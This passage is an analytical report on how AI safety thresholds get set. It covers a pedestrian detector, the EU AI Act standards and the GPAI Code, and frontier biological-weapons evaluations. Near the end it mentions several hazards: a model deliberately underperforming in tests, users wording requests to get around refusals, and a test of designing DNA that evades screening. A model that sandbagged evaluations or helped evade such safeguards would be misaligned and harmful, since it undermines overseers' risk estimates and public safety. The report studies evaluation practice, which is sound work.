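To support the 93 percent requirement, the team specified images of pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, from all angles, and partly hidden. It adapted these requirements from an earlier study, replacing the word "sufficient" with more specific wording. The team then simulated eight human figures in 616 scenes each, and used three figures for training and two for internal tests. The final test used the other three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids that SMIRK should ignore. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model led this test, on almost 209,000 images.

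| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version of SMIRK meets all its requirements under the limits as originally written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the system does. The detector alone produces too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixes this, but 2.3 percent of sequences then contain two or more misses, and the written requirement allows only 1 percent. The results tables use a 3 percent limit without explaining the change, which may be a simple slip, but the system passes only because of it.

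The 96.1 percent is also misleading, because it is a share of all 158,066 images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that contain no pedestrian. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 percent. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9 percent of the images that contained one. If cubes and pyramids had made up more than 7 percent of the images, even a perfect detector would have failed.

Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses. All the added misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker, perhaps because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. Readers can't see this pattern in the overall figure of 94.4 percent, but they can find it in the tables because the team tested men, women and children separately.

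Other anomaly detectors also have trouble telling the unfamiliar from the familiar. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested three methods on four image-recognition networks. When the detectors caught 95 percent of unfamiliar everyday photographs, they also wrongly rejected between 46 and 72 percent of familiar images. These rates don't apply to SMIRK, which uses a different method on much simpler scenes, but a developer who adds such a detector needs to set a limit on wrong rejections too.

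### From images to accidents

A safety engineer wants to know how often the car will hit someone. The share of images in which the detector finds a pedestrian is only loosely related to that, partly because the image test has its own definition of an error. If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian's upper body but misses the legs, the overlap with the correct box may fall below 50 percent, and the test counts a false detection even though the car should brake. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false detections in the final test were children, so the 0.21 percent in the table overstates how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

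Errors also tend to cluster in successive images. SMIRK checks at least ten images a second, so missing a pedestrian in one image delays detection by at most a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about two metres. Missing the same pedestrian many times in a row can be fatal. If the detector misses 7 percent of images and each miss is independent, it will miss five in a row about twice in a million attempts. If whatever hides the pedestrian in one image also hides them in the next four, the detector will miss all five 7 percent of the time.

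SMIRK's results are closer to the second case. With the anomaly detector, the system missed about 2 percent of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4 percent of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. In fact, 2.3 percent did, about six times as many. Burton therefore recommends that requirements also limit the number of consecutive errors. SMIRK's sequence requirement partly does this, but it does not distinguish two misses from five.

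The 7 percent limit counts missed pedestrians and wrongly rejected ones equally, but SMIRK's design makes a wrong rejection harder to recover from. After a miss, the detector can try again on the next image, whereas SMIRK ignores an object from then on once the anomaly detector has rejected it, under the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". A single wrong rejection before braking starts can therefore leave the pedestrian unprotected, however clear the later images are.

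A made-up example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose a car comes within seconds of hitting a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours, the driver fails to brake in one case in ten, and one in ten of the resulting collisions is fatal. To limit deaths to one per 10 million hours, the emergency system can fail in at most 1 percent of these encounters. Suppose the car has time to process five images and needs to recognise the pedestrian in only one. If misses are independent, the detector can miss 40 percent of images and still meet the target. If each miss lasts for the whole encounter, it can miss only 1 percent. The 7 percent in SMIRK's requirements would be far stricter than necessary if misses are independent, but seven times too lax if they last for the whole encounter.

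A car can hit a pedestrian even when its detector works perfectly. The team tested SMIRK in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of speed, distance, direction and appearance so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second (58 km/h), which had hardly slowed by the time of impact. Both runs satisfy the requirement because SMIRK only has to start braking.

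Choosing scenarios this way is a sensible way to find faults, but it doesn't give a random sample of what a driver would meet. Even if it did, 25 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11 percent of encounters. Supporting the 1 percent in the example above would take 299 successes, the same number as for the balcony rails. The mix of images also differs from real traffic. A third of the pedestrian images in SMIRK's final test showed a construction worker, a higher share than on most country roads, though a road with roadworks might have more.

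### After SMIRK

Borg and colleagues expected a dedicated standard for AI in road vehicles, and ISO published one in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers largely the same topics as AMLAS, from deriving safety requirements to data, testing and the assurance argument. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO issues quickly to meet demand. Henriksson and colleagues explain that ISO must turn a PAS into a full standard within six years or withdraw it.

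The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has mapped the objectives in its guidance on autonomous systems to those in AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, though they focus mainly on traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

Companies have reasons to keep their thresholds private. Borg and colleagues found industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the project went ahead only after most traces of who had contributed what were removed. SMIRK was a simulation with no customers, but a carmaker that published the rate of missed pedestrians it tolerated would be giving evidence to anyone who later sued it.

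The 2025 version of AMLAS publishes thresholds in a worked example about recognising stop signs. Paterson and colleagues start with the vehicle, which makes their reasoning easier to defend than SMIRK's. They ask how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images it will take of each, and how far away it must see a sign to stop comfortably. From this they conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of images within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1 percent of images.

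The example doesn't give the permitted number of missed signs, the number of signs on the route or the calculation that produces 95 percent, so a reader can follow the steps but can't check the result. The limit on false signs shows why the missing steps matter. At SMIRK's ten images a second, a detector just inside the 1 percent limit would report a false stop sign about every ten seconds. The car would be usable only if a later part of the system filtered out nearly all of these false reports, and the example sets no pass mark for that part.

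Paterson and colleagues then replace the three requirements with one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed ones, so a detector can miss more signs and still reach 0.90 if it reports fewer false ones. They say the developer must show that any model reaching 0.90 also meets the three original requirements, but they don't show this for the example.

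## What do ISO/IEC and European AI standards leave the provider to decide?

SMIRK's developers could take their 93 percent figure from a worked example because no law required a particular number. The EU's AI Act will soon require many AI products sold in the EU to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For help, providers can turn to the international standards that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write jointly, and to a separate set that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing for the Act.

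### What a management certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a process standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable, assess its AI systems against them, and consider the effects on people outside the organisation. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation picks the ones it needs and gives reasons for leaving out the rest.

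An auditor who issues a certificate confirms that this management system exists, meets the standard and operates in the part of the organisation named on the certificate. Suppose a company sells software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The auditor would look for a documented limit on the share of urgent patients the software may miss, and for records showing that staff tested against it. The standard sets no figure for this limit, so it could be 1 percent or 20 percent. The certificate is fair evidence that the company makes decisions about risk in an orderly way, but a hospital can't use it to find out how many urgent patients the software misses.

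Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set extra rules for the certifiers, such as what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under that general standard, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it to suggest that the product itself has passed.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives advice on managing AI risks but contains no requirements, so no certifier can audit against it. It follows ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, wrongly rejecting a job applicant counts only to the extent that it affects the company's objectives, though the company can make fairness one of them. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out this difference in a 2024 brief,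 *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It also says that ISO/IEC 42001 has different aims from the Act, although some of the standard's clauses could be reused.

Functional safety standards, which cover electronic systems that prevent accidents, do set numerical limits. IEC 61508, the parent standard, has four integrity levels. At the second-lowest, a system in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers calculate such rates for random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out chip. A neural network that rejects a construction worker as an anomaly has no such fault, so the calculation does not cover its error. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI components by whether engineers can assess them with existing functional safety methods, and acknowledges that no adequate methods exist for some of them. ISO and IEC started work on TS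 22440 to turn the report's ideas into requirements.

### The open words in Articles 9 to 15

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a regulated product, such as a medical device, depends on it for safety, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | What the provider must do | Wording that leaves the result open |
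|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life and test before release | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
| 10 | Control the quality of training, validation and test data | Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it up to date | It must show compliance with the other articles |
| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Traceability must be "appropriate" to its purpose |
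| 13 | Give users of the system instructions | The system must be "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | They must be able to do so "effectively" |
| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The level must be "appropriate" |

The Act specifies numbers in a few places. At least two people must normally confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it, and Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months.

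Article 9 also requires the provider to define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so a provider whose results tables used a looser limit than its written requirement, as SMIRK's did, would need a good explanation. But the article doesn't stop a provider from choosing the looser limit at the start. Article 15 requires the provider to declare its accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions, so a buyer can at least see the figure and compare it with a competitor's, provided both used the same metric and similar test data.

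### What the Commission asked for

Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request covers ten areas, including separate ones for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, although all three fall under Article 15. Technical documentation (Article 11) has no area of its own because the Commission expects other standards, mainly the one on quality management, to cover it.

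The request is ambiguous about how specific the standards should be. It requires "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking them only "where applicable". On accuracy, the standards must ensure an appropriate level, but they must also require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. They need to name metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A committee could therefore argue that a process standard fulfils most of the request. The request does define accuracy as how well the system does the job it was designed for, with the percentage of right answers as only one way of measuring it.

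The JRC had taken a middle position. It accepted that a general standard probably can't name the right accuracy metric and pass mark for every product, but it wanted the standard to specify how a provider picks them, which considerations come first, and what evidence shows that the choice suits the risks. It also pointed out that a standard that only gives advice can't support a presumption of conformity. On this view, the provider still chooses the metric and pass mark, but an assessor can reject a badly reasoned choice. This check is more useful the more precisely the standard describes good reasoning.

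The request gave the standards bodies ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. CEN-CENELEC had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would continue into 2026. According to the JRC brief, earlier delays were partly due to the difficulty of agreeing what each standard should cover.

### One standard cited, the others in draft

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The system must include procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting.

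Article 17, on quality management, is not one of the seven articles in the table above. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore be presumed to have a proper quality management system, but not to have an accurate product or an acceptable level of remaining risk. Under the Commission's request, a clause cannot be claimed to cover a legal requirement if it merely refers to another standard that addresses it.

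Under the October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the provider may meet each requirement in Articles 9 to 15 by using cited harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or a technical solution of its own. As an example of the last option, the draft describes a maker of fall detectors that develops its own approach after an in-depth risk assessment. Until the Commission cites more standards, providers have to rely mainly on the other three options.

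Drafts for three of the missing standards went out for comment in May 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Main article | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Not listed |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | 12 January 2027 |

None of their public samples contains a numerical pass mark. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". About four pages explain how to set the criteria, and annexes cover the evidence for them and fundamental rights. This resembles what the JRC asked for. It could stop a provider from setting a limit without giving reasons, but two providers could still give good reasons for different limits.

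CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, has the provider decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose, then answer set questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. That could take years for a missed cancer, and the provider has to estimate how many. The provider won't answer these questions for any hazard it overlooked in its risk analysis.

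The risk management and logging drafts also each list the other as a document needed to apply them, so a delay to one could hold up the other. The Commission had asked for standards to avoid such chains of references where possible.

CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure works well enough. It covers attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and requires tests against them. But where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain detailed pass marks for each kind of attack.

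Accuracy is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the project register of Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists a standard covering both accuracy and robustness, begun in September 2025, with a draft dated January 2027. DIN also lists prEN 18229-4, a standard on accuracy alone, begun on 4 August 2026, so the committee seems to have moved accuracy into its own document. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the process more transparent.

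### More time, but a fixed date

The EU responded to the delays by postponing the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for amending the AI Act, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that duties for uses listed in the Act now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

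The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law uses fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not an accuracy standard exists. Time is short even for the drafts that are further along. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and takes as long to be cited, providers will have about three months to apply it before December. 30 May is also after the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, unless the Commission extends the request.

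The amendment asks for further standards to help providers who must comply with both the AI Act and product law, such as the rules for medical devices. These are to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, but it has not yet cited any for accuracy.

### A hospital triage model

A hypothetical model reads each arriving patient's age, symptoms and vital signs and flags the patients a doctor should see at once. The figures in this example are made up.

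Under EN 18286, the provider has to document how it will comply with Article 15. The risk management draft would require the provider to set a limit on acceptable risk, and the logging draft would require logs that help with monitoring the model in use. None of these gives a figure for missed patients. The future accuracy standard probably won't either, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector. The provider therefore has to make several decisions itself.

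The provider first has to define "urgent". It could use the judgement of experienced nurses, but the model would then score well for repeating their mistakes. It could instead use what happened later, such as admission to intensive care within a day. But quick treatment may have kept an urgent patient out of intensive care, and the provider would then label that patient as not urgent.

The provider next chooses the metric. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive and 500 are urgent. The provider can raise the model's cut-off to flag fewer patients or lower it to flag more.

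| | Model that flags nobody | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients flagged | 0 of 500 | 450 of 500 (90%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Other patients flagged | 0 of 9,500 | 950 of 9,500 (10%) | 1,900 of 9,500 (20%) |
| All patients sorted correctly | 95% | 90% | 81% |

The useless model, which flags nobody, sorts the largest share of patients correctly. The Commission's definition of accuracy rules this model out because it doesn't do its job. But the definition doesn't help to choose between the two cut-offs. The low one misses half as many urgent patients but sends 950 more people to the front of the queue, where they may delay care for those who need it most.

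An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 100 of the 500 urgent patients are over 75. With the high cut-off, the model flags 376 of the 400 younger patients (94 percent) but only 74 of the 100 older ones, which still gives 90 percent overall. Article 13 requires the instructions to state performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The provider decides whether to report results by age, sex, ethnicity, language or some combination of these, and how large a gap between groups to tolerate.

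Small groups are hard to test. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer than one in twenty urgent patients, the provider needs to test it on 59 urgent patients with no misses. If 5 percent of arrivals are urgent, that takes 1,180 arrivals on average. For a group that makes up 2 percent of arrivals and has the same share of urgent patients, it takes 59,000, about a year's worth at a large hospital. If the model misses one patient, the provider needs 93 urgent patients, or 93,000 arrivals. Many providers will accept lower confidence for small groups or combine them. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no minimum sample size.

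The results depend on where the provider tests. At the hospital above, 450 of the 1,400 patients flagged with the high cut-off are urgent, or about one in three. At a hospital where only 2 percent of arrivals are urgent, fewer than one in six patients flagged by the same model would be urgent, and staff might start to ignore it. Other hospitals may also record symptoms differently. The provider can test at one hospital or twenty, on old records or live patients, as long as it can argue that the test suits the model's intended purpose.

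The provider also has to decide whether to test the model alone or together with the nurse who uses it. If the model finds 90 percent of urgent patients and the nurse spots half of those it misses, together they find 95 percent. If the nurse relies on the model and checks less carefully, the pair may do worse than the nurse alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions this tendency to over-rely on a system, called automation bias, but doesn't specify how to measure it.

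Finally, the provider needs a pass mark. Suppose nurses alone find 85 percent of urgent patients and the best rival model finds 95 percent. If the provider's model finds 90 percent, it passes when compared with the nurses but fails when compared with the rival. The provider could also base the pass mark on harm. Suppose the hospital sees 60,000 patients a year and one in 50 missed urgent patients dies because of the delay. Nurses alone would miss 450 urgent patients a year, of whom nine would die. With the high cut-off, the model would miss 300, of whom six would die. The low cut-off would reduce this to three deaths but add 5,700 needless flags a year. The provider could accept either cut-off because both lead to fewer deaths than nurses alone, or reject the high one because the low one would prevent three of the six deaths.

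The hospital's data would answer some of these questions, such as how often nurses miss urgent patients. Others are value judgements, such as how many needless flags are acceptable to save one life and how large a gap between age groups is tolerable.

An outside assessor may not look at these judgements before the product goes on sale, because for most uses on the Act's list the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Triage software can also be a medical device, in which case the 2026 amendment requires the provider to follow the procedure in medical device law, which often involves an outside body. That body can question the provider's clinical evidence, but the AI Act and its standards don't set a figure for missed patients at which it should refuse certification.

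### An attempt to turn the Act into benchmarks

In October 2024, before any of these drafts went out for comment, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried a more direct way of making the Act measurable. They released COMPL-AI, a set of tests for large language models. They derived 18 technical requirements from six principles in the Act, such as robustness and fairness, and matched the requirements with 27 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They tested 12 models and found weaknesses, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found shortcomings in the benchmarks.

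COMPL-AI shows that people outside the provider can choose the tests and apply the same ones to every model. It gives each model a score between 0 and 1 but sets no pass mark for compliance. It also tests models in general rather than products in use, so a language model could do well on general questions about bias and still miss more older patients than younger ones when used in a triage system.

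The European drafts left providers to choose tests for their own product and justify them. This suits a triage system better than a general benchmark would, but it lacks the common measure that COMPL-AI offered. The Commission's standardisation request doesn't cover general-purpose models such as those COMPL-AI tested, for which the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice.

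## How do frontier AI companies turn the Code of Practice into tests and risk tiers?

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not define what counts as a passing result. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, adds some of the missing detail in its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments.

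Signing the Code is voluntary. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Following the Code doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard, and adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the text.

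### From Article 55 to a release decision

The provider first writes a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risk. The framework must set out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and an estimate of when the provider's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The provider must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Within five business days of approving it, the provider must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

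Next, the provider identifies the risks. Every provider must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. The number and detail of the scenarios only have to be "appropriate", so one provider might describe a lone graduate with a pathogen while another describes ten groups.

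The provider then analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a percentage and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate". SOTIF doesn't require carmakers to quantify risk either.

Commitment 4 covers how to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it leaves the main choice to the provider. For each of the four risks, the provider must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The provider must also "justify" how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.

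A provider also has to include a safety margin, partly because testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a provider decides that a score of 80 percent on a biology test marks the start of a tier. It could start applying that tier's safeguards at 60 percent or at 79 percent, and either would leave a margin.

A model that reaches a dangerous tier can still go on sale. The tiers describe what the model can do, but whether the risk is acceptable also depends on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions. The provider can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, but it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model unless it then finds the risk acceptable.

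The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also explain how the provider scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can let the provider submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the provider sends an interim version with the justification in the meantime. The Code doesn't require the provider to wait for approval before releasing the model.

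### How specific the Code is about testing

Appendix 3 of the Code requires model evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". The results must be accurate within the test, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be repeatable. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If a criminal group could plausibly connect the model to a search engine and retrain it on biology papers, a test that only asks the original model questions would underestimate the danger.

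The appendix sets numbers for the testing process but not for test results. Evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days. A doctorate or three years of relevant work indicates that a tester is qualified. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an accepted model or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code is much more concrete about security than about biological weapons. A provider must protect its models against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must use at least 256-bit encryption for unreleased models, or an alternative that achieves the same objective. An assessor can check the encryption and can hire ten professionals to try to break in. For biological weapons, the Code refers only to "significantly lowering the barriers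 to entry" for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could have. The provider has to decide who those actors are and how much help is significant.

### Two points of comparison

The Code gives providers two things to compare themselves with instead of pass marks. One is the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers accept as the best available.

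This requirement stops a provider from relying on a test that its competitors abandoned two years ago, and it gets stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting the Code. But it mainly governs methods. If every leading company used the same excellent biology test, a provider would have to run one at least as good, but would still have to decide which score is too high. Because there are perhaps a dozen providers, the habits of a few companies also largely determine what counts as best practice.

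The other comparison determines whether a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The provider chooses a reference model that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different scenario for harm, its scores on relevant benchmarks are at most slightly higher, and it has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The reasoning resembles GAMAB, the principle that a new vehicle should be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

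A model that qualifies gets lighter treatment. For example, the provider can skip outside evaluation for that risk. This helps with smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model. A company's most capable new model will usually score higher than its predecessors, so the models that most need assessment are less likely to qualify. The comparison's reliability also depends on the reference model. A model from before the Code can serve as the reference without a full assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

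### The indicators that the drafters removed

Earlier drafts of the Code contained performance indicators, but the drafters removed them in the third draft in March 2025. In their statement on the final text, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they don't connect either to the indicators.

The introduction to the final Code contains an argument for leaving out fixed indicators. It calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and encourages providers to develop other methods that are as safe and more efficient. Fixed indicators could hinder this. If the Code had required a test of 500 multiple-choice questions on virology, for example, providers would have had to keep running it long after models could answer nearly every question.

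On the other hand, indicators would have made it easier for the AI Office to compare companies, or to compare one company's work from year to year. Any provider can call its testing rigorous, but the number of outside testers and the share of attacks that got past a filter are harder to embellish. Counting testers would have measured effort rather than safety, however. The share of successful attacks is closer to what the AI Office needs to know, but somebody would still have had to decide what share was tolerable.

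### Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has written a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It also has an older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is the public report on tests and safeguards that a company issues with a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, applies both the framework and the policy to a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky requests in biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser filters and is open only to vetted users.

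Anthropic begins with two scenarios. In one, people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, try to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" them obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In the other scenario, a well-resourced team wants to develop a new weapon, which would normally require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for that expertise.

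Both thresholds depend on capability, as the Code requires, and CB-2 can serve as the tier that the model hasn't reached. It is less clear that they are measurable, because no single measurement can show whether a model could replace a weapons specialist. Anthropic instead runs a set of tests that each cover part of the question. Its threshold for automated AI research is closer to being measurable, because the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

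### The tests and their pass marks

For each automated test, Anthropic sets a score that it considers "notable", and a result at or above that score is a warning.

| Test | Threshold it informs | Notable score | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen (two long tasks) | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
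| Designing DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | Met for one pathogen |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above 75% of human participants, with a second mark at the best participant | Above the 75% mark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Above a basic use of a specialised protein model | Above the mark |

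The virology pass mark is based on human scores on the same test, and the model scored more than two and a half times as high as the average expert. The card gives a pass mark of 0.80 for the planning tasks but no derivation. The model passed one of those tasks by 0.01, so it would have failed with a pass mark of 0.82. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

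The RNA test comes from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a numerical score, but they don't know what the score measures. They must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that will score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the test to 57 people from the top of the American job market and asked them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each limited to two hours of tool use. It passed the 75 percent mark on both parts, and on prediction it also beat the 90th percentile of the human participants.

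In one of the eight attempts, the model predicted the scores better than any human had. Anthropic's marks apply to the average attempt, but someone misusing the model could run it many times. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of reaching that level, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts does is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93 percent. The person would still have to recognise the best attempt, and one success in eight is a very rough estimate of the true rate.

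Anthropic also used expert red teaming, in which specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. A 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert has yet given any model that rating. The card doesn't specify what median, or how many ratings of 4, would put a model over CB-2.

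In a separate exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

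This result counts against placing the model below CB-2, because that threshold concerns replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap with specialists in this scenario, but says specialists still had a modest edge. For instance, they noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. Five teams are too few for a conclusive result, and planning to protect a crop may require different expertise from planning to build and release a weapon.

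### When the model refuses

A model may score badly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to try. Appendix 3 requires enough staff and engineering support to find refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates", but it doesn't prescribe how to score those refusals.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 40 percent if testers count refusals as failures, 57 percent if they exclude them, and 70 percent if they count them as successes. If the warning threshold is 50 percent, the model triggers a warning under the second and third scoring rules but not the first.

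In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in capability tests, where a success means that the model can do something dangerous. A refusal is the desired result in a test of safeguards, but under this rule it makes the model look more dangerous. Without the rule, the company could conclude that a model lacks an ability that it merely declined to show, and a user who words a request to get around the refusals could discover the ability after release.

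The rule can also cause false alarms. A model that refused every task would score 100 percent, and the company would learn nothing about what the model can do. The rule doesn't help if a model appears to cooperate but deliberately does badly, because testers would record the result as an ordinary failure.

Anthropic mostly used a different solution. For red teaming and the CB-1 tests, which were prone to refusals, it relied largely on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model without the training against harmful answers. This lets testers measure the ability directly, but in a version that will not be released. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects that some of its weaknesses were worse than the final model's. If so, the red teamers underestimated the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model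 and concluded that the difference only modestly reduced its confidence.

### The verdict

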